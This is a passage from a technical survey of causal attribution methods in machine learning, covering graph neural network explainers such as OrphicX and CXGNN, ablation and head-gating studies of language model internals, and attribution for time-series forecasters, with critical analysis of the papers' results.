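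The second setting simulated developing cells, and a network predicted each cell's stage of development from its gene activity. CIG was best at finding the transcription factors (proteins that control genes) that drove the simulation. The third setting used real blood cells, some of them exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers immune defences. CIG scored two to three times as high as the other methods at ranking the responding transcription factors above other genes.

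Some of this advantage is built in, because CIG moves credit from genes to the factors that control them, and the tests give higher scores to methods that rank those factors highly. When the researchers looked instead for genes whose activity had changed, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP did better. But the graph alone doesn't explain the results, because in the simulation CIG's attributions followed the particular change each cell was going through.

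Nobody knows the true causal graph for real cells, so Michiels and colleagues also tested CIG with deliberate errors in the graph. Adding false edges did little harm, but removing or reversing true ones made CIG worse. A hidden common cause is a harder problem, because CIG counts the hidden cause's influence as part of the direct effect of the inputs it acts on.

### OrphicX: causal factors inside an autoencoder

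*OrphicX*, from the team behind Gem and one further colleague, avoids scoring edges one at a time, because they depend on one another and a GNN combines them in non-linear ways. It looks for causes in a compressed description of the graph instead:

1. An encoder turns each node into 16 hidden numbers, or factors. The designers designate three of them as causal and the rest as spurious.
2. A decoder rebuilds the edges of the graph from all the factors. It also produces the explanation, a score for each edge, from the causal factors alone.
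3. Training maximises the influence of the causal factors on the GNN's output. It also penalises poor reconstruction, large explanations, and any difference between the GNN's output on the explanation and on the full graph.

The measure of influence in step 3 is information flow. Ordinary mutual information measures how much knowing the causal factors Z tells us about the output y. Information flow measures how much *setting* them does. The difference matters because node attributes X, such as the types of the atoms, may be related to the structure of the graph and also affect the output. OrphicX treats them as a confounder, or common cause, and removes their influence with Pearl's backdoor adjustment:

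P(y | do(Z)) = Σ_X P(y | Z, X) P(X)

Suppose half of all molecules contain nitrogen, exactly those molecules have a ring, and the GNN responds only to nitrogen. Knowing whether a molecule has a ring then reveals the output, so the mutual information between the ring and the output is one bit. The formula for information flow instead combines each structure with both kinds of atoms in their overall proportions. The output is equally likely to be either class whether or not there is a ring, so the information flow is zero, which is correct for a GNN that ignores rings.

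Combining the bonds of one molecule with the atoms of another produces off-distribution inputs, as marginal draws do for correlated features. Estimating the flow also takes a lot of computation, since with the paper's settings one estimate averages over 25 × 5 × 100 × 2 = 25,000 generated graphs. Unlike Gem, OrphicX needs no labels, but it needs the GNN's gradients, so it can't explain a model that only returns predictions.

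These are some of the results, as the percentage of the GNN's predictions that stayed the same when it received only the explanation:

| Dataset | Size of explanation | OrphicX | Gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 5 edges | 82.4 | 64.7 |
| BA-Shapes | 6 edges | 97.1 | 94.1 |
| Tree-Cycles | 6 edges | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Tree-Cycles | 8 edges | 100 | 100 |
| Mutag | smallest tested | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| Mutag | largest tested | 83.2 | 81.8 |
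| NCI1 | largest tested | 85.4 | 83.9 |

OrphicX did better on the molecular datasets, usually by a few percentage points. The results on the artificial datasets are weaker evidence, because the percentages imply only 34 or 35 test nodes, so the difference between 97.1% and 94.1% is one node.

The original Gem paper reported 93.4% for BA-Shapes with 5 edges, well above both figures in the first row. *PAGE* (2024), which introduces another rival method, also gives 64.7% for Gem, so the lower figure isn't unique to OrphicX's experiments. The original and later experiments may have used different GNNs or test nodes. Differences this large between runs of one method make the gaps between methods hard to interpret.

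To check the factors, the researchers added random noise to them and measured the GNN's accuracy on Mutag. Strong noise in the causal factors lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 82.6%, while the same noise in the spurious factors lowered it only to 92.6%. This confirms that training gave the causal factors more influence, as intended, but doesn't show that they correspond to anything chemical.

OrphicX also does not solve the problem of the two equivalent routes in the fraud example. Its encoder gives accounts A and B the same factors, so choosing between their edges is as arbitrary as it was for Gem's explainer.

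### CXGNN: a causal model around each node

Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, go further and deny that Gem and OrphicX give causal explanations at all. Their own method, CXGNN, has four steps:

1. Choose a reference node and build a structural causal model from the nodes within two steps of it. Each node and each edge has a hidden variable that stands for its effect on the reference node.
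2. Replace the unknown equations with small neural networks, because a full table of causes and effects grows exponentially with the number of variables.
3. Train these networks to predict the reference node's label from the effects of interventions on its neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every node in the graph. Select the node with the highest "expressivity", which for labels of 0 and 1 is the predicted probability of a 1, and return the subgraph around it.

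In the paper's small example, node A is connected to B and C, and B is also connected to D. A scores 0.241, B 0.235, C 0.182 and D 0.130, so CXGNN returns the subgraph around A.

The example also contains a mistake about interventions. To find the probability that A = 1 when someone sets C to 1, Behnam and Wang add a probability of 0.25 from cases where C is 1 to a probability of 0.33 from cases where C is 0. This is wrong because setting C to 1 leaves no cases where C is 0, and because a sum of this kind could exceed 1.

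They tested CXGNN on artificial graphs in which a known pattern, such as a five-node house, determines the label. The main measure is how often an explainer returns exactly the nodes of that pattern. Precision, which the paper calls recall, is the share of returned nodes that belong to it. All figures are percentages:

| Graphs | CXGNN, exact match | OrphicX, exact match | Gem, exact match | CXGNN, precision | Gem, precision |
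|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network + house | 100 | 39.0 | 0.8 | 100 | 39.2 |
| Random network + grid | 44.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 60.6 | 50.9 |
| Random network + cycle | 67.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 45.4 |
| Tree + house | 99.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 61.7 | 38.8 |
| Tree + cycle | 61.2 | 21.0 | 1.2 | 68.2 | 34.7 |
| Tree + grid | 46.0 | 33.0 | 1.0 | 49.1 | 41.2 |

CXGNN seems to win this comparison easily, but the comparison has serious problems. The worst is that CXGNN is trained on node labels that are 1 for nodes in the correct pattern and 0 for all others, and then selects the node most likely to have a 1. Its training labels therefore contain the answer it is tested on. The small networks' inputs are random numbers, so the labels are their main source of information about the pattern.

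As printed, the algorithms also never run the GNN, so they would return the same explanation whether the GNN had learned to recognise houses or something else.

Some of the paper's figures cannot be right. For houses on trees, it reports that 99.4% of explanations match exactly but that the average precision is 61.7%. An explanation that matches exactly has a precision of 100%, so the average would have to be at least 99.4%.

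Exact matching is also unfair to Gem, which ranks edges and lets the user decide how many to keep. On random networks with houses, Gem's explanations included 98.2% of the correct nodes with a precision of 39.2%. The graphs have about 12 nodes and the house has 5, so returning every node would give a precision of about 42%. Gem was apparently returning almost the entire graph, and keeping fewer edges could have changed its score substantially.

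Behnam and Wang report match rates of 67% and 75% for CXGNN on two sets of real molecules. They use a looser rule, counting an explanation as a match if it lies inside the correct pattern and covers at least 60% of it. Every such explanation has a precision of 100%, so the average precision should be at least as high as the match rate, but they report averages of only 21% and 16%.

### Are Granger-based explainers causal?

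Behnam and Wang write that earlier causality-inspired explainers "are not causal explanations in essence". They explain in a footnote that Granger causality can show that one variable helps to predict another, but not which is the cause and which is the effect.

The footnote describes Granger's definition incorrectly. The definition does give a direction, although it can be the wrong one, as the example of leaflets and sales showed. The footnote would fit ordinary correlation better.

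The objection is even weaker for a fixed model. A GNN calculates its output from its edges, so deleting an edge can change the predicted probability, but not the reverse. Gem's deletions are interventions on the GNN's input, like masking in CXPlain, so the causal direction is clear. In this respect, Gem has a better claim to be causal than CXGNN, which intervenes in a separate model that doesn't use the GNN.

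The objection does matter for claims about the data. Including a shadow on an X-ray could greatly reduce a model's error in predicting pneumonia, but a reader couldn't tell from the score that the pneumonia caused the shadow.

Behnam and Wang's motivating example mixes up these two kinds of claim. In the example, a house determines the label but usually appears on a tree, and the GNN learns to recognise the tree because that is easier. They want an explainer to return the house. That would explain the label correctly but not the GNN, and it would hide the fault that an engineer needs to find.

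### Where the causal graphs come from

Chattopadhyay and colleagues take their causal model from the network's architecture, which anyone with access to the network can check. CIG's graph for blood cells comes from a database of published biology. The graph may contain errors, but biologists can correct them. The graphs used by OrphicX and CXGNN have weaker support.

OrphicX assumes that node attributes affect both the structure of a graph and the GNN's output. They affect the output because the GNN receives them as inputs. The assumption that they affect the structure is a claim about how molecules form, and the paper doesn't test it. Measuring the effect of a real bond doesn't require this assumption, because the edges and the attributes are separate inputs and we can change one while keeping the other fixed. Confounding becomes an issue only because OrphicX intervenes on hidden factors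 that its encoder has calculated from both the edges and the attributes. Setting those factors has a real effect on the output of the decoder and GNN together, but the factors are products of the explainer's training.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) add in *CIDER* that OrphicX ignores dependence between its hidden factors, much as Gem ignores dependence between edges. If they are right, OrphicX has moved the problem from edges to hidden factors, where it is harder to see.

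CXGNN turns the edges of the input graph into causal relations whose direction depends on the reference node. If nodes A and B are connected, B is a cause of A when A is the reference, and the reverse when B is. A bond between two atoms has no such direction, and the data do not supply one. Behnam and Wang note that causal properties cannot be recovered from the joint distribution of graphs and labels alone, so CXGNN's causal conclusions depend entirely on the assumed structure. They also acknowledge that CXGNN may fail if a graph contains no causal subgraph of the kind they assume.

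### What independent comparisons show

Most comparisons of these explainers come from papers that introduce another one, and new methods usually come first in such papers. CIDER did so in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it and measured how well an explanation predicted a molecule's true label. Gem beat OrphicX at all four explanation sizes on both MUTAG and NCI1. With the smallest explanations on MUTAG, Gem's accuracy was 57.0% and OrphicX's was 44.2%. This reverses the ranking in OrphicX's own tests, probably in part because Gem learns from the true labels, while OrphicX is trained only to reproduce the GNN's output.

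Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) compared existing explainers in *GNNX-BENCH* and found that none was best on every dataset. Their survey of explainers includes Gem. They recommended GNNExplainer and RCExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal reliably changes the prediction.

Kosan and colleagues' stability tests are more revealing than their ranking. They ran five explainers, not including Gem, on the same GNN from different random starting points. They then measured the overlap between the ten-edge explanations as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. For GNNExplainer on a dataset of film collaborations, the overlap was only 0.18 or 0.19, although the explanations hardly differed in quality. Many different subgraphs can evidently support the same prediction. When they removed the explanations and retrained the GNN, it often still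 predicted about as well as before. A causal explainer that returns one subgraph as *the* cause would face the same difficulty.

More recent benchmarks differ on whether there should be a correct answer to compare explanations with. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses real molecules with labels that follow known structural rules, and includes tasks in which no particular part of the molecule should stand out. It avoids labels like those in MUTAG because they may depend on subtler factors than the familiar chemical groups. In OrphicX's data, for example, an expert marked the patterns thought to make molecules mutagenic, but only 739 of the 933 molecules containing them (79%) were in the mutagenic class.

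In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) reject planted answers because a GNN may have learned something different from the rule its designers had in mind. They generated about two million explanations with eight explainers and checked them against the GNN's behaviour. One of their measures deletes edges from most to least important and counts how often the output falls faster than with a random order. Chance would give a score of roughly 0.5, although ties count against the explainer.

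Input×Gradient multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. When the GNN classified nodes, this method scored 0.86 for edges, while GNNExplainer scored 0.54 and took far longer. Input×Gradient matched or beat the more elaborate methods on most tasks, and Nerini and colleagues recommend it as the default.

The September 2026 paper *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* tested methods that look for small changes to a graph, including added edges, that would alter the prediction. Newer methods had improved on several measures, but again none was consistently best, and the paper calls for more standardised benchmarks. Such a benchmark would be especially useful for the explainers in dispute here. Nerini and colleagues compared eight methods, but not Gem, OrphicX or CXGNN, so their large comparison does not show whether any of these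 three explains a GNN better than multiplying its inputs by their gradients.

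## Attributing predictions to internal parts of a network

The error-drop score extends easily from a network's inputs to its internal parts. We disable one part, run the network again and measure how much the loss rises. This is called ablation, and researchers have applied it to the filters of image networks, to the attention heads and layers of language models, and to whole experts. If a replaces the output of part A, the score is

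Δ_A = L(y, f(x | do(A = a))) − L(y, f(x)).

*CausAdv* (2024) uses a simple version. It calls a filter in the last convolutional layer of an image network causal if removing only that filter lowers the probability of the predicted class. This is the same as a positive error drop when the loss is cross-entropy and the label is the predicted class. For language, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes how Michel and colleagues set each of BERT's 144 attention heads to zero in turn and found that most mattered little.

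### What changes when the part is internal

As with inputs, the score for an internal part describes one fixed network, can be negative, depends on the replacement value, and misses parts that duplicate one another.

Granger's definition of causality does not extend to internal parts of a network. His 1980 axiom excludes from the information set any variable that is an exact function of others, and a part's output is an exact function of the network's inputs. Once the inputs are known, adding the part's output cannot improve the best possible forecast. A part's score is causal only as the effect of an intervention, and the case for that interpretation is strong here. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model's computation as a structural causal model and notes that, unlike in most causal research, the equations are known exactly.

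Attributing a prediction to an internal part of a network differs from attributing it to an input in two ways. First, the part's value is computed from earlier parts rather than taken from the data, so a replacement value can contradict information about the same example that remains elsewhere in the network. Second, later parts can react to the change. Disabling an early layer changes what every later layer receives, whereas masking one input leaves the other inputs unchanged.

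### Ranking filters with a fitted causal model

Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, wanted to rank filters without retraining the network after each removal, which they describe as the standard test. They fitted a structural causal model to each of three networks that classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

1. Each filter becomes a variable, and its causes are all the filters in the layer before.
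2. A filter's response to an image is a grid of numbers. The researchers reduce it to one number, the square root of the sum of the squares.
3. They set a random 10% of a layer's filters to zero and record the later responses, so that the data include interventions.
4. For each filter, a linear regression predicts its number from the numbers in the layer before.

The method ranks a filter by setting its number to zero in the equations, working out the consequences in later layers, and recording how far the causal model's accuracy falls. Step 2 discards a lot of information, including location, so a response of 5 in one corner of the image gives the same number as a response of 5 in the opposite corner.

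As a check, they classified the images with the equations alone:

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| LeNet-5 | 70.6% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 72.7% |

Narendra and colleagues call these results satisfactory, but the LeNet-5 result is a concern. A faithful model of a network would reproduce its mistakes. The model of LeNet-5 is right 12.4 percentage points more often than LeNet-5 itself, so the two must disagree on at least 12.4% of the images. The close match for VGG19 is more encouraging, although two classifiers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

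When each filter's response was reduced to a single bit, the best equations predicted individual filters with an average accuracy of about 98%, yet the whole causal model classified images worse than random guessing. Evidently, a model of the network can be poor even when each of its equations fits well.

In the final ranking, filters 15, 11 and 20 are the most important in VGG19's first layer, and filters 8, 55 and 10 are the least important. Narendra and colleagues did not check this ranking by setting the same filters to zero in VGG19 itself. Doing so would require no retraining and would use the network's exact equations instead of an approximation.

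### Learning gates for attention heads

A language model such as Llama predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a gate of 0 disables the head. Training adjusts all the gates together to make the correct text more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed.

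The loss alone can't settle every gate. If a head has no effect on the task, its gate can end up anywhere, and a value near 1 would wrongly suggest that the head matters. Nam and colleagues therefore add a weak push to the loss:

L(G) = −Σ ln P(y | x; G) − λ Σ ln(G/(1 − G))

The first sum runs over the examples and the second over the heads, with extreme values of the second logarithm cut off so that the prediction loss dominates. The procedure has three steps:

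1. Fit the gates with λ = 0.
2. From that starting point, fit them again with a positive λ, which pushes gates open. The result is G⁺.
3. From the same starting point, fit them with a negative λ, which pushes gates shut. The result is G⁻.

A head's two gates determine its role:

| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

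For example, a head with gates of 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.90 for irrelevance and 0.05 for each of the other two roles.

An interfering head is the counterpart of an input with a negative error drop. Disabling it makes the right token more probable, so training tends to shut its gate. CXPlain's shares cannot properly represent a negative error drop, whereas head gating has a separate category for interfering heads. But the two measures are not interchangeable, because the error drop is computed by removing one head from the intact model, while a gate reflects what the head does when training has also adjusted all the others. For example, two heads that do the same job both have an error drop of zero. If the push to shut gates closes one of them, the loss will keep the other open, so one looks irrelevant and the other facilitating, and chance may determine which.

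Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions. They started from the gates in G⁺, set heads to 0 or 1 in order of their scores, and compared the probability of the correct text. Disabling facilitating heads lowered that probability, disabling irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and disabling interfering heads raised it until no interfering heads remained. This confirms that the scores predict the effect of ablation in the gated model, but the experiment does not test the effect of disabling the same heads in the ordinary model.

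The roles also varied greatly among ten runs from different random starting points. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, counting a head if its score was at least 0.5:

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in any run | Interfering in every run | Interfering in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Commonsense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

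On syntax, more than half of the heads interfered in at least one of the ten runs, but none interfered in all of them. The label "interfering" therefore describes a head's role in one working combination of heads, of which there seem to be many. Nam and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and recommend fitting the gates several times.

Facilitation scores were significantly higher for heads identified by causal mediation analysis, an established method that copies a head's output from one prompt into a run on another and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The comparison is a little generous because it used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 runs.

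A contrastive version fits the gates to preserve one ability and destroy another. In one test, the gates were fitted to preserve learning a task from examples and destroy following a written instruction. On turning singular nouns into plurals, a task not used in the fitting, accuracy fell only from 98% to 92% with examples but from 98% to 0% with an instruction. Gates fitted for the reverse also damaged the ability they were meant to preserve, cutting accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%, so the two abilities seem to share some heads.

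Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, use head gating to repair a model. They fit gates separately for confident errors and confident correct answers, then switch off six to eight heads that support the errors or fail to support the correct answers. They report that this made the confidence of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B more reliable without reducing accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their choice of heads is open to doubt because they typically fit the gates on fewer than 50 examples and rank candidates for removal by the larger of the two gate values. A head that interferes with correct answers has two low gates, so it ranks near the bottom even though it is the strongest candidate for removal.

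### What should replace a disabled part?

Head gating disables a head by shrinking its output to zero. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an internal part. The usual alternatives are to replace the part's output with its average (mean ablation) or with its output on another, randomly chosen input (resample ablation). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how using zero differs from using the mean by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Setting the output to zero removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

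Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a fourth choice, the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(f(X | do(A = a)), f(X))]

Suppose that a part outputs −1 or 3 equally often and the rest of the network squares this number, so the network's output is 1 or 9. If the loss is the squared distance from the intact network's output, the four choices give:

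| Replacement | Value | New output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Resampled | −1 or 3 | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Optimal | 2.24 | 5 | 16 |

All four replacements remove all of the part's information about the input, yet the losses range from 16 to 41. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information, from spoofing, in which the replacement gives the rest of the network misleading information. The optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements, so any loss above its own must come from spoofing. A random replacement can't have a lower loss than the optimal constant, because its loss is an average over the constants it might draw, and none of them has a lower loss than the optimal one.

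They measured the gap on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of that with zero, 33.0% of that with the mean and 17.7% of that with resampling. Zero ablation therefore made a typical part look about nine times as important as the optimal constant did.

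The choice matters even more when researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do a task by itself, because they then replace everything else at once. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections, the circuits they found with optimal constants had a loss 62% lower than those found with means and 88% lower than those found with resampling. Part of this success may come from the constants themselves, because a constant fitted to one task can carry information about the task, though not about a particular prompt. For instance, it can carry the information that the answer is always a name.

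Like the label-free scores for inputs, optimal ablation compares the altered network's output with the intact network's output rather than with the correct answer, so its result is never negative and cannot identify an interfering head. Finding the constant also takes computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

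Results from 2026 suggest that the choice of replacement value matters less for ranking single parts than for measuring their effects. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP of GPT-2 small ranked highest for factual recall whether activations were replaced with zeros, means or values from another prompt, though the effect sizes differed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found a much larger difference for circuits, depending on the test. When the researchers removed the parts they had identified, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When they kept only those parts, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resample ablation. The higher figure is misleading, because zero ablation also removes the parts that normally oppose the prediction.

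Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They use pairs of statements that differ only in one detail, which makes one true and the other false. If a neuron's value is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, replacing it with v amounts to a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. If a neuron has a value of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, setting it to zero does not remove its signal for either statement. For the true statement, zero is a dose of −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. For the false statement, it is a dose of +4, which makes the signal four times as strong without reversing it.

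### When later layers compensate

Even with a perfect replacement, there is still the problem that disabling one part of a network changes what later parts compute. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A layer's direct effect is what its own output contributes to the logit while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect, which the error drop reflects, is the change in the logit when we disable the layer and let the later layers respond.

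When McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, since disabling a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. In one example, they disabled attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also compensated by lowering it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

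The error drop can shrink by more than 70%. For example, if only two tokens are plausible, the right one might lead by 3 logits, with a layer contributing 2 of them directly. Without compensation, disabling the layer cuts the lead to 1 and raises the loss by 0.265. If later layers restore 70% of the lost 2 logits, the lead is 2.4 and the loss rises by only 0.038, a seventh as much. This smaller increase correctly measures the effect of the layer failing, but it is a poor guide to how much the layer contributes when the whole network is working.

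An earlier study suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

More recent work suggests that much of the compensation is part of normal operation rather than a response to damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other during ordinary use in five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. When one layer's output was doubled, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When the layer was removed, the opposition weakened, and in some cases the next layer pushed in the removed layer's direction instead.

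Ahmad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for single neurons and other small units. In four language models, they varied how strongly they intervened on the one or two neurons that mattered most for judging statements true or false, and measured the contributions of 81 later units. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the strength of the intervention, and 52 of those 68 worked against the main neurons. Suppose that an early neuron adds 3 to the right answer's score and a later one subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, for a total of 2. Disabling the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The later neuron has only stopped subtracting, though the smaller drop can look like active compensation. The evidence covers one task, and the researchers chose units whose links to words about truth were easy to interpret, so other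 kinds of compensation may work differently.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how compensation changes with size in the Pythia family of language models. They used prompts like the one about Mary and John and disabled the heads that retrieve the correct name. The measure is the correct name's lead over the other name, in logits. They then repeated the test while holding the main compensating heads at their ordinary outputs:

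| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with compensating heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, disabling heads that support the right answer slightly increased its lead. An error drop based on the choice between the two names would probably be negative, making the heads look harmful, so a negative score does not by itself show that a part works against the correct answer.

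Compensation was much weaker in the larger models, so error drops may understate a part's role less in those models. But the study covers only one simple task and stops at 12 billion parameters, far below the largest current models. Holding the other heads fixed doesn't fully solve the problem. In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the fall was twice the contribution removed, perhaps because the frozen heads were responding to a signal that was no longer there.

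Another remedy is to disable parts together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small by measuring how much each head matters after the main heads are disabled. Its AUC for identifying known backup heads was between 0.94 and 0.97, depending on the replacement value, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 for disabling heads one at a time. The search requires knowing the main heads first, and single ablations may miss those too if other heads can cover for them.

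## Time-series models: what the model uses and what drives the data

Granger's definition was about forecasting, where it is easy to confuse which past values a model uses with which series drive which in the world. Suppose a shop runs its promotions just before Christmas and its sales model receives no dates. The model will learn to forecast high sales from a promotion, and masking the promotion will raise its error, whether or not promotions increase sales. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) warns that people can misread even a faithful attribution as evidence that the promotion caused sales, when it shows only that the model relied on the promotion signal.

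### A good forecast from the wrong day

Neighbouring values in a time series tend to be similar, so a model can forecast well from a value that does not drive the outcome. Suppose that a thick-walled building's heating demand depends on the outdoor temperature two days earlier, plus noise with variance 1. Temperature also has variance 1, and its correlation from one day to the next is 0.95. A model that uses the temperature from two days earlier has an error variance of 1.0. A second model that applies the same rule to yesterday's temperature has an error variance of only 1.1. An attribution for the second model should credit yesterday's temperature, although the temperature a day earlier drives demand.

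A small gap in accuracy doesn't mean that the data can't settle the matter. Qian and Qian (2026), in *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, calculate how often the best possible test would choose the wrong one of two delays:

P(wrong) = Φ(−√(nΔ) / 2σ)

Here n is the number of observations, Δ is the gap between the two error variances, σ² is the variance of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the heating example, the probability is about 6% after 100 days and less than one in a million after 1,000, although the gap in accuracy is the same.

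In practice, people choose the model with the lowest measured error. Qian and Qian prove that this always picks the right delay if that delay's true error is lower than every other candidate's by more than twice the largest mistake in measuring any candidate's error. The condition held in 97,238 of 450,000 simulated comparisons, and the choice was right in all of them. In the rest, it was wrong 19.48% of the time. The condition is hard to check outside a simulation because nobody knows the candidates' true errors. The guarantee also assumes that the right delay is among the candidates.

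### Three forecasters that are hard to tell apart

A July 2026 preprint, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), tests attribution methods on three models that forecast a series from its last two values, the older x₁ and the newer x₂:

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

In the first case, x₂ = δx₁ + ε, where ε is random noise. The two values are correlated, but only f₂ uses x₁, so x₁ should score zero under f₁ and more than zero under f₂.

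In the second case, x₂ = δx₁ exactly. The bracket in f₃ is then always zero, so f₃ and f₁ make the same forecast from every input that can occur. The preprint requires models that agree on all possible data to get the same attributions, which means that x₁ should score zero under f₃ too. These are the scores it reports for x₁:

| Method | f₁ (should be zero) | f₂ (should be positive) | f₃ (should be zero) |
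|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt Shapley values to sequences, TS-MULE is a version of LIME, and Dynamask learns which values it can blur without changing the prediction. ShapTime and TS-MULE fail on both f₁ and f₃, while the other SHAP methods and the gradient methods fail only on f₃. FIT and WinIT miss the real influence in f₂. Only Dynamask passes all three tests, and it does so narrowly. Its score of 0.01 under f₂ counts as a success, although the same score under f₁ counts as a failure for TS-MULE.

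The preprint also states a theorem that SHAP, with either marginal or conditional draws, assigns importance to x₁ in a model like f₁. The preprint's own table contradicts this for KernelSHAP, and the table is correct, because SHAP can assign importance to an input that the model ignores only when it uses conditional draws.

Whether crediting x₁ under f₃ is a mistake depends on the question being asked, as does the choice between marginal and conditional draws. A corrupted older value would change f₃'s forecast but not f₁'s. *Forecasting Is Not Attribution* (2026), which studies models of advertising and sales, points out more generally that two models with the same forecasting error can respond differently to altered inputs.

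### The error-drop score when one value fixes the other

The preprint does not test the error-drop score, but we can calculate it for the second case. Suppose the next value is βx₂ plus noise, x₁ and x₂ have mean zero, and x₂ has variance V. Because f₁ and f₃ make the same forecasts, they start with the same average squared error.

Masking x₁ with zero leaves f₁ unchanged but turns f₃ into (β + γ)x₂. This adds γx₂ to the forecast error of f₃ and raises its average loss by γ²V. Masking x₂ raises the average loss of f₁ by β²V. It also turns f₃ into −γδx₁, which equals −γx₂, and raises its average loss by (β + γ)²V.

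Refitting gives zero in every case, as it did for the duplicated barometer reading, because the new predictor can compute either value from the other.

The gradient scores in the preprint imply that γ and δ are both 0.5 in size. Taking them as positive, with β = 1 and V = 1, the average error drops are:

| Model | Masking x₁ | Masking x₂ | Refitting without x₁ | Refitting without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
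| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₃ | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

Masking gives x₁ a score of 0.25 under f₃, which is wrong by the preprint's standard. The entire score comes from pairs of values that never occur, a zero followed by a nonzero value. Refitting avoids this problem but gives x₂ a score of zero under f₁, although x₂ is the only input f₁ uses.

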